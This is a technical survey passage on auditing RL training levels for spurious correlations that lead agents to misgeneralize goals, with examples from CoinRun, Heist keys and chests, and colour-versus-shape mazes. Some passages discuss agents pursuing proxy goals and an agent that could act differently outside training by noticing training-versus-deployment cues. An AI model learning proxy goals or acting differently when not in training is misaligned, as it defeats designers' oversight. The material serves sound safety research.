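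The confound shows up when each row of data represents one door. Suppose each wall has one door and the exceptions are split equally among the other three walls. The upper door is then the goal in 90% of levels, and each of the others in 3.3%. Whether a door is the goal has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Knowing whether the door is in the upper wall removes 0.536 bits, or 66%, and the correlation between the two is 0.87. The auditor can calculate this without a player because the rules of the task determine which door gives the reward.

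For Fetch, each row of data should describe one object. Suppose that every level has one key and one other object, that 90% of the keys are yellow, and that 90% of the other objects are not. Whether an object gives reward then has an entropy of 1 bit, and its colour provides 0.531 bits of information about this. Colour adds nothing once the auditor knows whether the object is a key, but the type of object still adds 0.469 bits once the auditor knows its colour. With this many exceptions to the colour pattern, the reward almost certainly depends on whether the object is a key, not on whether it is yellow. The same method works for Lava-Position with one row per cell.

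The exceptions that let an auditor identify a confound may still be too few for the learner to avoid it. Chen and colleagues trained agents on a reward function that a network had learned from comparisons between pairs of recorded episodes, rather than on the true reward. In Lava-Position, with a budget of 600 comparisons, these agents averaged a return of 3.51. A method that chose its comparisons more carefully raised this to 7.21. In a separate test with a smaller standard budget, the ordinary method still failed in some runs after 900 comparisons and became as consistent as the new method only at 1,500. More data therefore helped in these tasks, though slowly.

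### Features that predict each other but not the reward

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents four driving tasks and four tasks for a simulated robot arm. Most pair two features in training and change the pairing in testing. The paper calls the correlation a distraction if one of the features is irrelevant to the task, and a composition if both are relevant.

The last column of the table shows the test reward of Soft Actor-Critic, a standard training algorithm, after the change. A value of 1 equals the reward the algorithm earned in the training environment.

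| Task | Pattern in training | Type | Row that shows it | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Green cube on the left, red cube on the right | Distraction | Level | 0.58 |
| Wipe | Slant of the dirty strip matches the side the cube is on | Distraction | Level | 0.16 |
| Brightness | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | Distraction | Level | 0.56 |
| CarType | Slow trucks, fast motorcycles | Distraction | Level | 0.63 |
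| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | Composition | Level | 0.26 |
| Door | Low handle on a near door, high handle on a far one | Composition | Level | 0.08 |
| Crossing | Pedestrian crosses only on a green light | Composition | Time step | 0.81 |
| Behavior | The other car always drives aggressively | Composition | None | 0.13 |

A ranking by mutual information with reward could miss all of these. In Lift, the cube's colour is harmful because the robot can infer the cube's position from it. But a robot that lifts green and red cubes equally well earns the same reward with both, so colour has 0 bits of mutual information with success and ranks last. Ding and colleagues built this into their formal model, in which the hidden cause of the correlation affects the state of the world but not the reward directly.

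The mutual information between the two features shows the problem. In Lift, colour and side share 1 bit, the maximum, if both colours are equally common. Ding and colleagues state on their project page that the red block is always on the right in training and the green block always on the left. The auditor can therefore report that colour and position always go together, but cannot tell from the log which of them the robot will use. The problem is harder to detect in Behavior, where the other car's driving style never varies, so even a table of every pair of features would not show it.

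The size of the dependence also predicts the harm poorly. The patterns in the table all hold throughout training, yet the reward after the change ranges from 8% to 81% of its normal value. These figures do not show whether the agent pursued a different goal or failed at the original one. A robot arm that reaches for the wrong side of its table because the cube is red could be doing either.

Knowing whether a correlation is a distraction or a composition helps a designer choose a remedy. Ding and colleagues added a penalty that encourages the network to ignore inputs. The penalty made agents more robust to distractions but not to compositions, as one would expect if the agent needs both features in a composition. The designer of Lift can remove the colour without changing the task. A robot can't open a door without knowing where the handle is, so the designer of Door has to generate near doors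 with high handles instead.

Two later works report the same kind of failure as in Ding's distraction tasks. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent on factual questions, which it usually solved with web search, and mathematical ones, which required running code. The factual questions carried a short text marker. When this marker was added to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent balancing a pole received 4 useful measurements and 8 extra ones that were correlated with the best action in training but were noise in testing. The agent came to rely on the extra ones. In both cases an auditor would do better to compare the feature with the agent's actions than with its reward, using one row of data per question or time step.

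### Keys and Chests

In another experiment from 2022, Langosco and colleagues adapted the Procgen game Heist into a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking over it. When it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up one key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, but none for picking up keys.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Collecting the extra keys did not increase its total reward and delayed the last part of it, which lowers the discounted return. Occasionally the agent started trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, in the top right corner of the screen, and continued for the rest of the episode.

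Langosco and colleagues also report a much lower return on the test levels than in training. That comparison is weaker evidence than the agent's behaviour, because the number of chests an agent can open may differ between the two sets of levels.

An audit of the training levels would flag key collection. Suppose that each level has 3 keys and 6 chests, and that a log contains equal numbers of episodes in which the agent collects 0, 1, 2 and 3 keys. The agent opens one chest per key, except that in 10% of the episodes with any keys it runs out of time with one key unused. The number of keys collected then has a correlation of 0.97 with the number of chests opened, and knowing it removes 1.64 of the 2.00 bits of uncertainty about the return. Knowing the number of chests opened as well removes another 0.35 bits, and once that number is known, the number of keys adds no information. The auditor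 can see that the reward follows the number of chests opened and that key collection predicts it very strongly.

However, a harmless generator would produce the same kind of alarm, because chests can't be opened without keys, so any competent player collects keys. The auditor cannot tell from the score whether the agent will collect keys only to open chests or keep collecting them when they are no longer useful.

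To find out whether the levels could teach the difference, the auditor has to work out when a key is useless. Let a level have *K* keys and *M* chests, and let *c* be the number of keys the agent has collected, including those it has used. These keys can open at most *c* chests, so another key can help only if *c* < *M*.

In training, levels have twice as many chests as keys (*M* = 2*K*). Since *c* can never exceed *K*, it is always less than *M*, and every remaining key can open another chest if there is time to reach one. In testing, levels have twice as many keys as chests (*K* = 2*M*), so keys stop being useful once the agent has *M* of them, half of the keys in the level. An auditor who added a column for "has at least as many keys as the level has chests" would find "no" at every step of every training episode. The complete absence of "yes" is a better warning than the correlation of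 0.97. One remedy is to generate some training levels with spare keys.

An audit using the strict definition of a distinguishing level would give no such warning here. A player who cared only about keys would have no reason to open a chest, so the training levels do distinguish "collect keys" from "open chests". Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This mixed goal did well in training, and an auditor who tested only "collect keys" would have missed it.

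### Episode length

Episode length will rank near the top of many audits, often for a trivial reason. In a maze with no dangers, an episode ends when the agent succeeds or when time runs out, so whether it ended early carries the same information as whether the agent succeeded. In CoinRun the correlation is weaker, because the character's death also ends the episode early.

Length also affects the return directly if each step reduces the reward, or if the auditor uses discounted returns. Langosco and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.999 and a reward of 10 for the coin. A coin collected after 100 steps adds about 9.0 to the discounted return, and one collected after 500 steps adds about 6.1. Two agents that both collect every coin will have different discounted returns if one is slower.

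An auditor can usually set aside an alarm about a correlation between short episodes and reward, because an agent gains nothing by ending an episode early unless it does so by succeeding. The exception is an environment where each step reduces the reward and the agent can end the episode by dying. An agent that cannot reach the goal would then get the most reward by dying quickly, which means the reward itself is misspecified.

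In one experiment, the designer's time limit changed what agents learned. In Monster Gridworld, an environment from the 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues, an agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with 5 apples, 5 shields and 5 monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to look for shields while there are monsters and for apples once the monsters are gone.

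Shah and colleagues trained 10 agents on episodes of 25 steps, 10 on episodes of 100 and 10 on episodes of 200. They discarded the best and worst agents from each group and tested each of the others on 100 episodes of 200 steps. The agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200, while those trained on 100 behaved almost identically to those trained on 200.

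Shah and colleagues attribute this to what the agents saw in training. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in short episodes. After that, a trained agent has often destroyed all the monsters, and shields are no longer useful. The agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced this and learned to go for apples.

An audit of the 25-step log would not flag episode length, because every episode has the same length. It would probably flag shields, though an auditor might reasonably dismiss them as a useful means of preventing losses. As with the keys, the warning sign is a situation that is rare in the log, in this case steps with no monsters left. The auditor can look for such gaps by running the trained agent past the training limit and comparing the new log with the original. A feature deserves attention if it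 has values that are common in the long episodes but rare in the short ones.

### Telling false alarms from confounds

Most features that score highly in an audit will be harmless, but for different reasons, so the auditor needs more than one check.

Many generator parameters predict reward only because they make a level harder. An agent fails more often in large mazes than in small ones, but it can't make the maze smaller, so small size can't become a goal it pursues. These false alarms should fade as the agent improves. Suppose half the mazes are small and half are large, and an early copy of the agent solves 80% of the small ones and 40% of the large ones. Knowing the size then provides 0.125 bits of information about success, which is 13% of the uncertainty. If a later copy solves 99% and 97%, size provides only 0.004 bits, or 3%. Reaching the end of a CoinRun level, by contrast, predicts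 reward just as well when the agent is an expert.

A parameter that passes this check can still be a cue. Cube colour in Lift has no effect on difficulty, and the agent cannot change it, but it reveals the cube's position. Before dismissing a parameter, the auditor should also calculate its mutual information with the location and appearance of whatever earns the reward.

Other features predict the reward only because they result from success. For example, the coin disappears when the character takes it, so its disappearance predicts the reward perfectly. A feature has to be visible before the agent reaches the goal to guide it there, so the auditor can recalculate the score using the feature's value a few steps before the reward. Features that only result from success will then lose most of their predictive power.

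A timing check can miss a confound if the agent can produce the consequence without succeeding. The other three Confusing Minigrid tasks rely on this. The agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. In episodes where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, but the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. Chen and colleagues found that, in their tasks, networks learning a reward function from recorded episodes often picked up the misleading feature and then rewarded the wrong behaviour.

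The danger is smaller when the agent trains on the true reward, because it can learn by trying that standing still in the wrong place earns nothing. The danger is greater when the log consists mostly of successes. Chen and colleagues limited low-return episodes to 10% of their data to imitate settings where failures have serious consequences. An auditor of such data should look for episodes in which the agent stopped somewhere else. One of the tasks produces some of these episodes because obstacles that appear at random can block the agent's way.

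Alarms about necessary steps, such as collecting keys, are the hardest to dismiss, because one agent can treat the step as a sensible means to its goal while another treats it as a proxy goal. The auditor can work out when the step stops being useful, as with the keys above, and count how often that happens in the log. If it never happens, the auditor needs new levels where it does, such as mazes with spare keys or grids without monsters. A trained agent can play these levels as a test, and the designer can also add them to training.

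Related work on robots supports changing the scene instead of collecting more of the same data. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a robot arm that had to learn that closeness to a laptop mattered. When the training data consisted of corrections to the arm's movements, every model tested learned to respond to the place where the laptop and a cup first stood. When the data included edits that moved the laptop away, only one of the models learned something close to the correct rule, which suggests that the right data are necessary but not always sufficient.

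The remaining false alarms are due to chance. Permutation tests and corrections for multiple testing reduce their number. An auditor of a generator can also produce a fresh dataset on demand, which an auditor of medical images usually can't. If 10 of 200 irrelevant features pass a 5% threshold in the first log, on average only 0.5 of them will pass again in a second log from new seeds. The second log has to use new levels as well as new episodes, or the peculiarities of the old levels will reappear. A correlation caused by the player's habits will also survive this check if the same player produces both logs.

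A chance correlation can be a real confound if the agent trains on a fixed set of levels. In 100 levels, the largest of 200 accidental correlations will typically be about 0.3. It would vanish in a new sample from the generator, but the agent trains on the same 100 levels thousands of times, and in those levels the feature predicts reward. The auditor of a fixed training set should therefore measure the correlations in that exact set, and use fresh seeds only to find out whether the generator or the selection of levels caused them.

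## Why does an audit fail on features that never vary separately?

Every score in an audit depends on variation in the log. A feature with the same value in every row has an entropy of 0, which leaves no room for mutual information. For a constant feature $X$, the reward $R$ and any third variable $Z$,

$$0\le I(X;R\mid Z)\le H(X\mid Z)\le H(X)=0.$$

A constant therefore scores 0 bits no matter what else the auditor controls for, and controlling for the constant leaves every other score unchanged. In a list sorted by score, the constant ends up at the bottom, as the coin's position did in CoinRun, beside harmless features that vary but are unrelated to reward.

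An audit also fails when two features always vary together. Two features are perfectly tied if the value of either one determines the value of the other in every row. Both then divide the rows into the same groups, with different labels. Mutual information depends only on the groups, so the two features get the same score, the same permutation test result and the same conditional score given any third feature. The coin and the end of the level were tied this way in the first CoinRun log, and a longer log from the same generator would not have separated them.

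Feature-selection software can hide the fact that two features always vary together. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* (Borboudakis and Tsamardinos, 2021) discusses an older classification that calls a feature strongly relevant if it adds information once all the others are known. A feature and its exact copy both fail this test, so in CoinRun a program that kept only strongly relevant features would discard both the coin and the end of the level. Other programs keep one of the two, and which one they keep can change from sample to sample. An auditor who sees the coin selected in one log and the end of the level in another may attribute the difference to chance, when it arises because the two features always vary together.

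Borboudakis and Tsamardinos consider it misleading to report only one of several equally predictive sets of features. They call a feature replaceable if it belongs to some, but not all, of the smallest sets that predict the outcome as well as possible. The coin and the end of the level are both replaceable.

### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues built a maze that shows both failures. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared at a random place in each new maze, so going to a fixed location did not work. They then tested it in mazes with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually went for the gem, doing so 89% of the time (*n* = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. If the runs were independent, the true rate is probably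 between 82% and 94%.

An audit of the training mazes could not have predicted this choice. With one row per maze, the target is always a yellow line, so colour and shape are both constants and score 0 bits. With one row per cell, they tie. Suppose each maze has 100 open cells, one of which holds the line, and nothing else in the maze is yellow. Whether a cell gives reward then has an entropy of 0.081 bits. "Contains something yellow" and "contains a line" each carry all 0.081 bits, so neither adds anything to the other. Neither table contains any evidence that would distinguish colour from shape.

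The agent's preference for colour must therefore come from something other than the rewards, such as the network, the training algorithm or how the two objects look on screen. Brown and Young's agents trained under the same kind of tie and tended to follow shape, so an auditor can't assume that agents will always prefer colour.

The test also has no correct answer, because the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and neither object is one. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designer wanted lines rather than gems. We should read the 89% as a preference that the training did not determine, not as an error rate.

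### Levels that cannot separate two goals

The definitions of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concern what an agent could gain or lose in a level, whatever the log happens to contain. In a non-distinguishing level, as defined earlier, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is optimal for the intended goal too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also grade the levels that do separate the goals. A level is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy $\tilde\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return for the intended goal by more than *C*:

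$$V^{R}(\tilde\pi;\theta)<\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)-C.$$

If *C* is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. If *C* is larger, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy there can reduce reward, but never by more than *C*.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main example is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze, with "go to the corner" as the proxy goal. The mouse gets its reward when it reaches the cheese and can then keep walking. If the cheese is in the corner, the level is non-distinguishing because the same route is best for both goals. If the cheese is partway along the only corridor to the corner, the level is still non-distinguishing, because a mouse hurrying to the corner reaches the cheese as early as possible. If the level is an open room with several equally short routes to the corner, and only some of them pass the cheese, it is distinguishing. A corner-seeking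 mouse may still happen to choose a route with cheese, so they call such levels "possibly" distinguishing.

A log from the corridor can mislead an auditor. Some mice will stop at the cheese and earn the reward without reaching the corner, so conditional mutual information with reward will be higher for the cheese than for the corner. Yet a mouse that heads straight for the corner loses no reward in these levels. A log from the open room can cause the opposite error. If every logged mouse happened to pass the cheese, the columns for cheese and corner would match, even though the level can separate the two goals. The auditor therefore has to work out what the best routes to the proxy would earn, as well as what the logged players earned.

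An older version of this problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches an agent behave optimally and tries to infer its reward function. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate two reasons why the observer can fail. Representational unidentifiability arises because the same behaviour can be described by different reward functions. For example, doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to every state, changes none of the agent's decisions, so no experiment can reveal the difference. This category also includes a reward that is the same everywhere, which would make any behaviour optimal. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions fit the observed behaviour equally well but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

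In one example, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to a square called *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, somewhat less and choose a shortest path to *x* that passes through *y*. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in that grid. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that it does value *y*. Another arrangement shows that it prefers *y* if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4.

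Langosco and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralization, which can arise when the situations that separate an agent's goal from the intended one appear only after training. The problems differ in that, during training, the designer knows the reward function and is uncertain about what the agent will pursue. But an auditor who watches the finished agent on the training levels faces the same ambiguity as Amin and Singh's observer. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the ambiguity also remains when a person acts alongside the agent, if they share only a single environment.

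### Two ties that new levels do not break

A designer can make many features vary separately by changing the generator, but this doesn't work for the fact of being in training. Let *T* be the statement "this episode is part of training". *T* is true in every row of the audit data, so its entropy is 0. An agent that collected coins only while *T* was true would earn the same training reward as one that always collected them. Adding new levels doesn't help, because *T* is also true in any level used for training.

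Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge a more general form of this problem. Their approach relies on being able to train in distinguishing levels once they are identified. They say that other assumptions may be necessary if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, and point to Trinh and colleagues, who let the agent hand over to an expert.

The auditor can still narrow the problem, because an agent can't respond to *T* itself, only to something it observes that differs between training and use, such as picture quality or the date on a clock. If the designer has recordings from the place where the agent will work, the auditor can train a classifier to tell them apart from training recordings and check which cues it uses. The designer can then vary those cues in training. This won't reveal cues that appear only later, and a more capable agent might notice a difference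 that the classifier missed.

The intended goal also never varies separately from whatever produces the reward. An audit compares features with the recorded reward. Suppose an auditor of CoinRun adds a column for "the program issued a reward". This column matches the reward in every row by construction, and once the auditor knows its value, knowing whether the character took the coin adds 0 bits of information about the reward. Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, but the program still issues a reward exactly when the character takes the coin.

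To separate those two events, a level would have to produce a reward without a coin, for example through a bug. An agent that exploited the bug would get the reward, so training on that level would teach the wrong behavior, and the audit would rank "the program issued a reward" above the coin. Adding more levels like this would make the problem worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that distinguishing levels have a reliable reward signal, but they note that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these rare cases.

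*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) addresses a related ambiguity by giving the learner a preference among models. The learner acts in a room and considers different models of how its reward arises, including some in which the reward depends on the world outside. The paper proposes penalising models that need more memory, on the intuition that modelling the room alone takes less memory than modelling the outside world as well. The penalty can work only if the correct model is the smaller one.

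An auditor can also check the recorded reward against a second measurement. For example, people could watch a sample of episodes and note whether the character took the coin. Any disagreement between their notes and the recorded reward would expose a fault in the reward. If the two agreed in every sampled episode, the tie would remain, but the auditor could put an upper limit on how often they differ.

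### Reporting what never varied

The same kind of limit applies to every constant and tie, as in the earlier example of 10,000 levels without an exception. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the general formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For *n* independent levels without an exception and a confidence level of 1 − *α*, the upper limit on the exception rate is

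$$p_u=1-\alpha^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln\alpha}{n}.$$

For 95% confidence, *α* is 0.05 and −ln *α* is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. Finding no exception in 300 levels therefore bounds the rate at 1%, and finding none in 30,000 bounds it at 0.01%. A rate of 0.01% would still mean about 430,000 exceptions among the 4.3 billion CoinRun seeds.

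In an audit, a low limit on the rate of exceptions means that the generator provides very little evidence against the proxy goal, because exceptions are the levels that could help distinguish it from the intended goal. A low limit is reassuring in surgery because the events being counted there are complications. How many exceptions an agent needs is a separate question, but finding none in 30,000 levels is a good reason to change the generator.

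In this rule, *n* is the number of independent levels. If a feature is the same in every episode on a given level, 300 episodes on 10 levels give an *n* of only 10. If an auditor's program recognises only half of all exceptions, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study that found no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. An auditor who reports 20 ties and wants 95% confidence in all 20 limits together can divide *α* by 20, which also gives about 6/*n*. The limit applies only to levels from the same generator with the same settings.

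An audit report should therefore include two lists besides the ranking. The first should contain every feature that never changed, with its value and the number of levels. The second should group tied features, so that "touches the coin" and "arrives at the end" share one line and one score. A program can find exact ties by renumbering the values in each column in order of first appearance and looking for identical columns. The second list should also include pairs with only two or three exceptions, along with the number of exceptions. Someone who knows the intended goal can then check both lists for patterns that might not hold when the agent is in use.

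Medical researchers have a similar problem when several sets of measurements predict an outcome equally well. *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults* looks for variables that appear in every such set and treats them as the most plausible causes. This would not help with a perfect tie in CoinRun, where one set contains the coin, another contains the end of the level, and no variable appears in both. The study also says that once the candidates are narrowed down, relatively few targeted experiments can separate true causes from mere correlates, and auditors can run such experiments too.

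### Breaking a tie by intervention

An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value instead of waiting for it to vary. The designer of the yellow-line maze could add two worthless objects to every training maze, a yellow gem and a red line. If the auditor records one row per object, a third of the rows have a reward, and the reward has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Colour and shape still get equal scores of 0.252 bits each, but the auditor can't infer a tie from equal scores alone, because shape adds another 0.667 bits once the colour is known, and colour adds the same amount once the shape is known.

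Amin and Singh prove that a few well-chosen environments can reveal an agent's rewards if the experimenter can decide what every action does. For *d* states and an error of at most *ε*, the number of experiments grows in proportion to log(*d*/*ε*). The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament. Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds to find the point where the agent would switch.

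Most designers have less control than this. Amin and Singh also simulated 10 × 10 grids in which the experimenter could only build walls. The best square was worth 10, and even the best method that used a single maze had an average worst-case error of more than 5.

An agent can sometimes break a correlation by its own actions. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes an agent that is rewarded for testing a causal model of its environment. In their grid world, food restores health and keys open chests. In two of the three layouts, the agent usually has a key by the time it eats. The food signal is also noisy, so "food present while holding a key" predicts a rise in health better than "food present" does. A model based on ordinary play therefore tends to include a false link from keys to health.

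The model predicts each feature from the features one step earlier. Volodin and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding the agent for finding evidence against it:

- The edge method tests one link in the model, such as the link from keys to health, by rewarding the agent for making the first feature high and the second low.
- The node method rewards the agent for setting one feature to a chosen value while changing as little else as possible.
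- The loss method rewards the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly.

An agent can disprove the false link by opening a chest, which uses up its key, and then eating. Volodin and colleagues add such episodes to the log and refit the model.

In the two layouts with the false link, random play and play for the game's own reward almost never led to the correct model. Interventions led to it more often. Volodin and colleagues compared all three intervention methods in one layout, and the loss method did best there because the other two first have to choose the right feature or link to test. They note that a better causal learning method would still fail without interventions, since it would have to rely on the same observations. In the third layout, where items appeared in random places, even random play was enough. A designer who controls the generator may therefore find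 it easier to randomise the layout than to train an agent to experiment.

This approach requires hand-designed features and an agent whose actions can vary them separately. No action in the original CoinRun moves the coin away from the end of the level, so the designer has to move it. The experiments measured whether the causal model was correct, not which goal an agent would learn.

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) tests which features a trained policy relies on by intervening on them. It selects critical states, where the agent's expected future reward is higher than in any state it could move to next. In each one, it sets a single feature to a value that produces an unusual situation, then runs the policy for up to three steps. The policy may do badly only because the change has made the task impossible, so *ReCCoVER* also trains policies without access to certain features and flags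 the state only if one of them does much better after the same change.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested this in two small games. In the first, a taxi has to take passengers to their destinations. Each passenger has a descriptor that normally matches the destination, and they trained a policy to rely on the descriptor. ReCCoVER flagged 4 of 16 critical states, all of them just before the taxi dropped off a passenger. In the second game, they trained a policy to copy the car in front and ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged 1 of 2 critical states, the one at the light. After they retrained the policies to use the features ReCCoVER suggested for those situations, it flagged none.

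These tests were easy because Gajcin and Dusparic had created the faults themselves and knew which features to suspect. They compared only three or four sets of features per game and did some of the analysis by hand, and they describe the work as exploratory. The taxi game's five features allow 32 sets, and each additional feature doubles that number.

ReCCoVER also requires a simulator that can change one feature without changing the others, and a reward that stays correct after the change. In the taxi game, the reward depends on the real destination, so a policy that follows the descriptor does badly once the two differ. If the recorded reward were wrong, ReCCoVER would compare the policies using that wrong reward.

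## What is missed when features are listed by hand and tested one at a time?

An auditor lists features in human terms, such as "coin", "yellow" and "end of the level", but the agent learns from grids of pixel values. The list may therefore omit a feature that guides the agent. Even if the list is complete, testing features one at a time will miss those that predict reward only in combination.

### A single colour channel

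In the yellow-line maze, the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigated the cause by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and testing them on more than 10 million episodes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found that the agent in the original maze often could not see the objects. The program shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The researchers therefore consider the original result relatively weak. An auditor looking at the full-size pictures would have recorded a visible line in every level.

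Their simplified maze was always 5 × 5, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the training seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents went for the line and others for the gem. A preference for yellow cannot explain the difference, because neither line is yellow.

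Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the agent receiving each picture as three separate grids of numbers, the red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone, and which one it comes to rely on is arbitrary. A green line looks just like the line from training in the green channel, but it is dark in the red channel, where the gem is bright.

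By this reasoning, the red line should have divided the agents too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect it didn't because of the maze's background textures, whose colours favour some channels over others. When they made the backgrounds black, the results for red and green lines became much more similar.

A single colour channel explains only part of the agents' behaviour. Among the agents trained on black backgrounds, the preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between a yellow gem and a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The red line is visible only in the red channel, where a yellow line looks the same, so these agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. About half pursued the gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

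An auditor who thought of colour channels could add them to the list, but on a black background the yellow line shows up in both the red and green channels, so this would add another tie between features. The auditor could learn more from the textured mazes by measuring how clearly the line stands out from the background in each channel.

### Two features that predict reward only together

Suppose a generator tosses a fair coin to put a key on the left or right, and another to put a door on the left or right. The player gets a reward only when the two are on different sides. Four kinds of level are equally common:

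| Key | Door | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | No |
| Left | Right | Yes |
| Right | Left | Yes |
| Right | Right | No |

The reward has an entropy of 1 bit. Half the levels with the key on the left give a reward, and so do half of those with the key on the right, so the key's side carries 0 bits about the reward. The same is true of the door. Together they determine the reward completely:

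$$I(K;R)=I(D;R)=0,\qquad I(K,D;R)=1\text{ bit}.$$

A conditional test can find this pattern, since $I(D;R\mid K)$ is also 1 bit, but only if the auditor thinks to condition on the key. An auditor who had listed "key and door on different sides" as a feature would have found it immediately.

Scores of exactly 0 require exact balance. If the generator put the key on the left in 60% of levels, the door's side would carry 0.029 bits, which is easy to detect in 10,000 levels. But generators often draw their parameters independently and with equal probabilities, which produces the balance that hides a combination.

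The number of tests grows quickly when features are also tested in combination. C-Procgen exposes more than 200 parameters across its 16 games, and a list of 200 features contains 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. Testing all the pairs at the 5% threshold would produce about 995 false alarms if no pair were related to reward. With the Bonferroni correction, each pair would need at least 397,999 shuffles, or nearly 8 billion for all the pairs. Testing all the triples the same way would take over 26 million shuffles per triple.

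A formula for the *p*-value can replace the shuffling, but combinations also divide the data more finely. If each feature has 10 bins, a triple has 1,000 possible values, and 10,000 levels provide only about 10 examples of each. The estimate of mutual information is then too high by about 0.07 bits on average, compared with 0.0006 bits for a single feature. Testing pairs may not be enough. If the reward depends on whether an odd number of three fair yes-or-no features are "yes", every pair of them carries 0 bits of information about the reward.

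### The same debate about language datasets

Researchers who build language datasets have argued for several years about single features and combinations of features. Much of the debate concerns SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A model reads a premise, such as "Animals are running", and a hypothesis, such as "Animals are outdoors", and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

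The word-by-word test in *Competency Problems* covers about 28,000 words from SNLI. Without bias, each label would appear with a word a third of the time. Under the paper's strict threshold, a word that appears 100 times is suspicious if one label appears with it about 57% of the time, while about 36% is enough for a word that appears 10,000 times. A ranking by pointwise mutual information depends only on how far a word's share departs from a third, so it would miss common words with such small deviations.

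These small deviations seem to affect trained models. For each label, the paper compares the 50 words with the strongest statistical evidence of bias with the 50 with the weakest. It gives a model one word at a time and leaves the other sentence empty. The model gave the suspected label 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more probability for the words with the strongest evidence. The paper acknowledges that single words are very unnatural input, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

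*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that removing single-word correlations is not enough. Its toy dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, so every single-word test gives 0 bits, as with the key and the door. A model can still memorise the pairs, and if it learns that "very good" is positive, it will misread "not very good".

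Balancing pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but also what the model needs to learn. If "very good" were labeled positive in half its examples and negative in the other half, a model could learn nothing about its meaning from the dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that balancing every combination, up to the length of the longest text, leaves no learnable signal. They do not know whether any intermediate amount of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps enough to learn from.

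This problem is less serious for a game designer, who knows which event should earn the reward and wants that event to predict it. The designer does not have to balance the other features perfectly, as long as the intended event adds information about the reward beyond everything else the agent can see. The auditor can test for this by hiding the intended event and checking how well a trained model predicts reward from what is left.

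### Partial-input baselines

Language researchers call this kind of test a partial-input baseline. They train a model on part of each example, such as the hypothesis without the premise, and measure its accuracy on new examples. High accuracy shows that the visible part contains clues to the answer. The model can use combinations of features that nobody listed.

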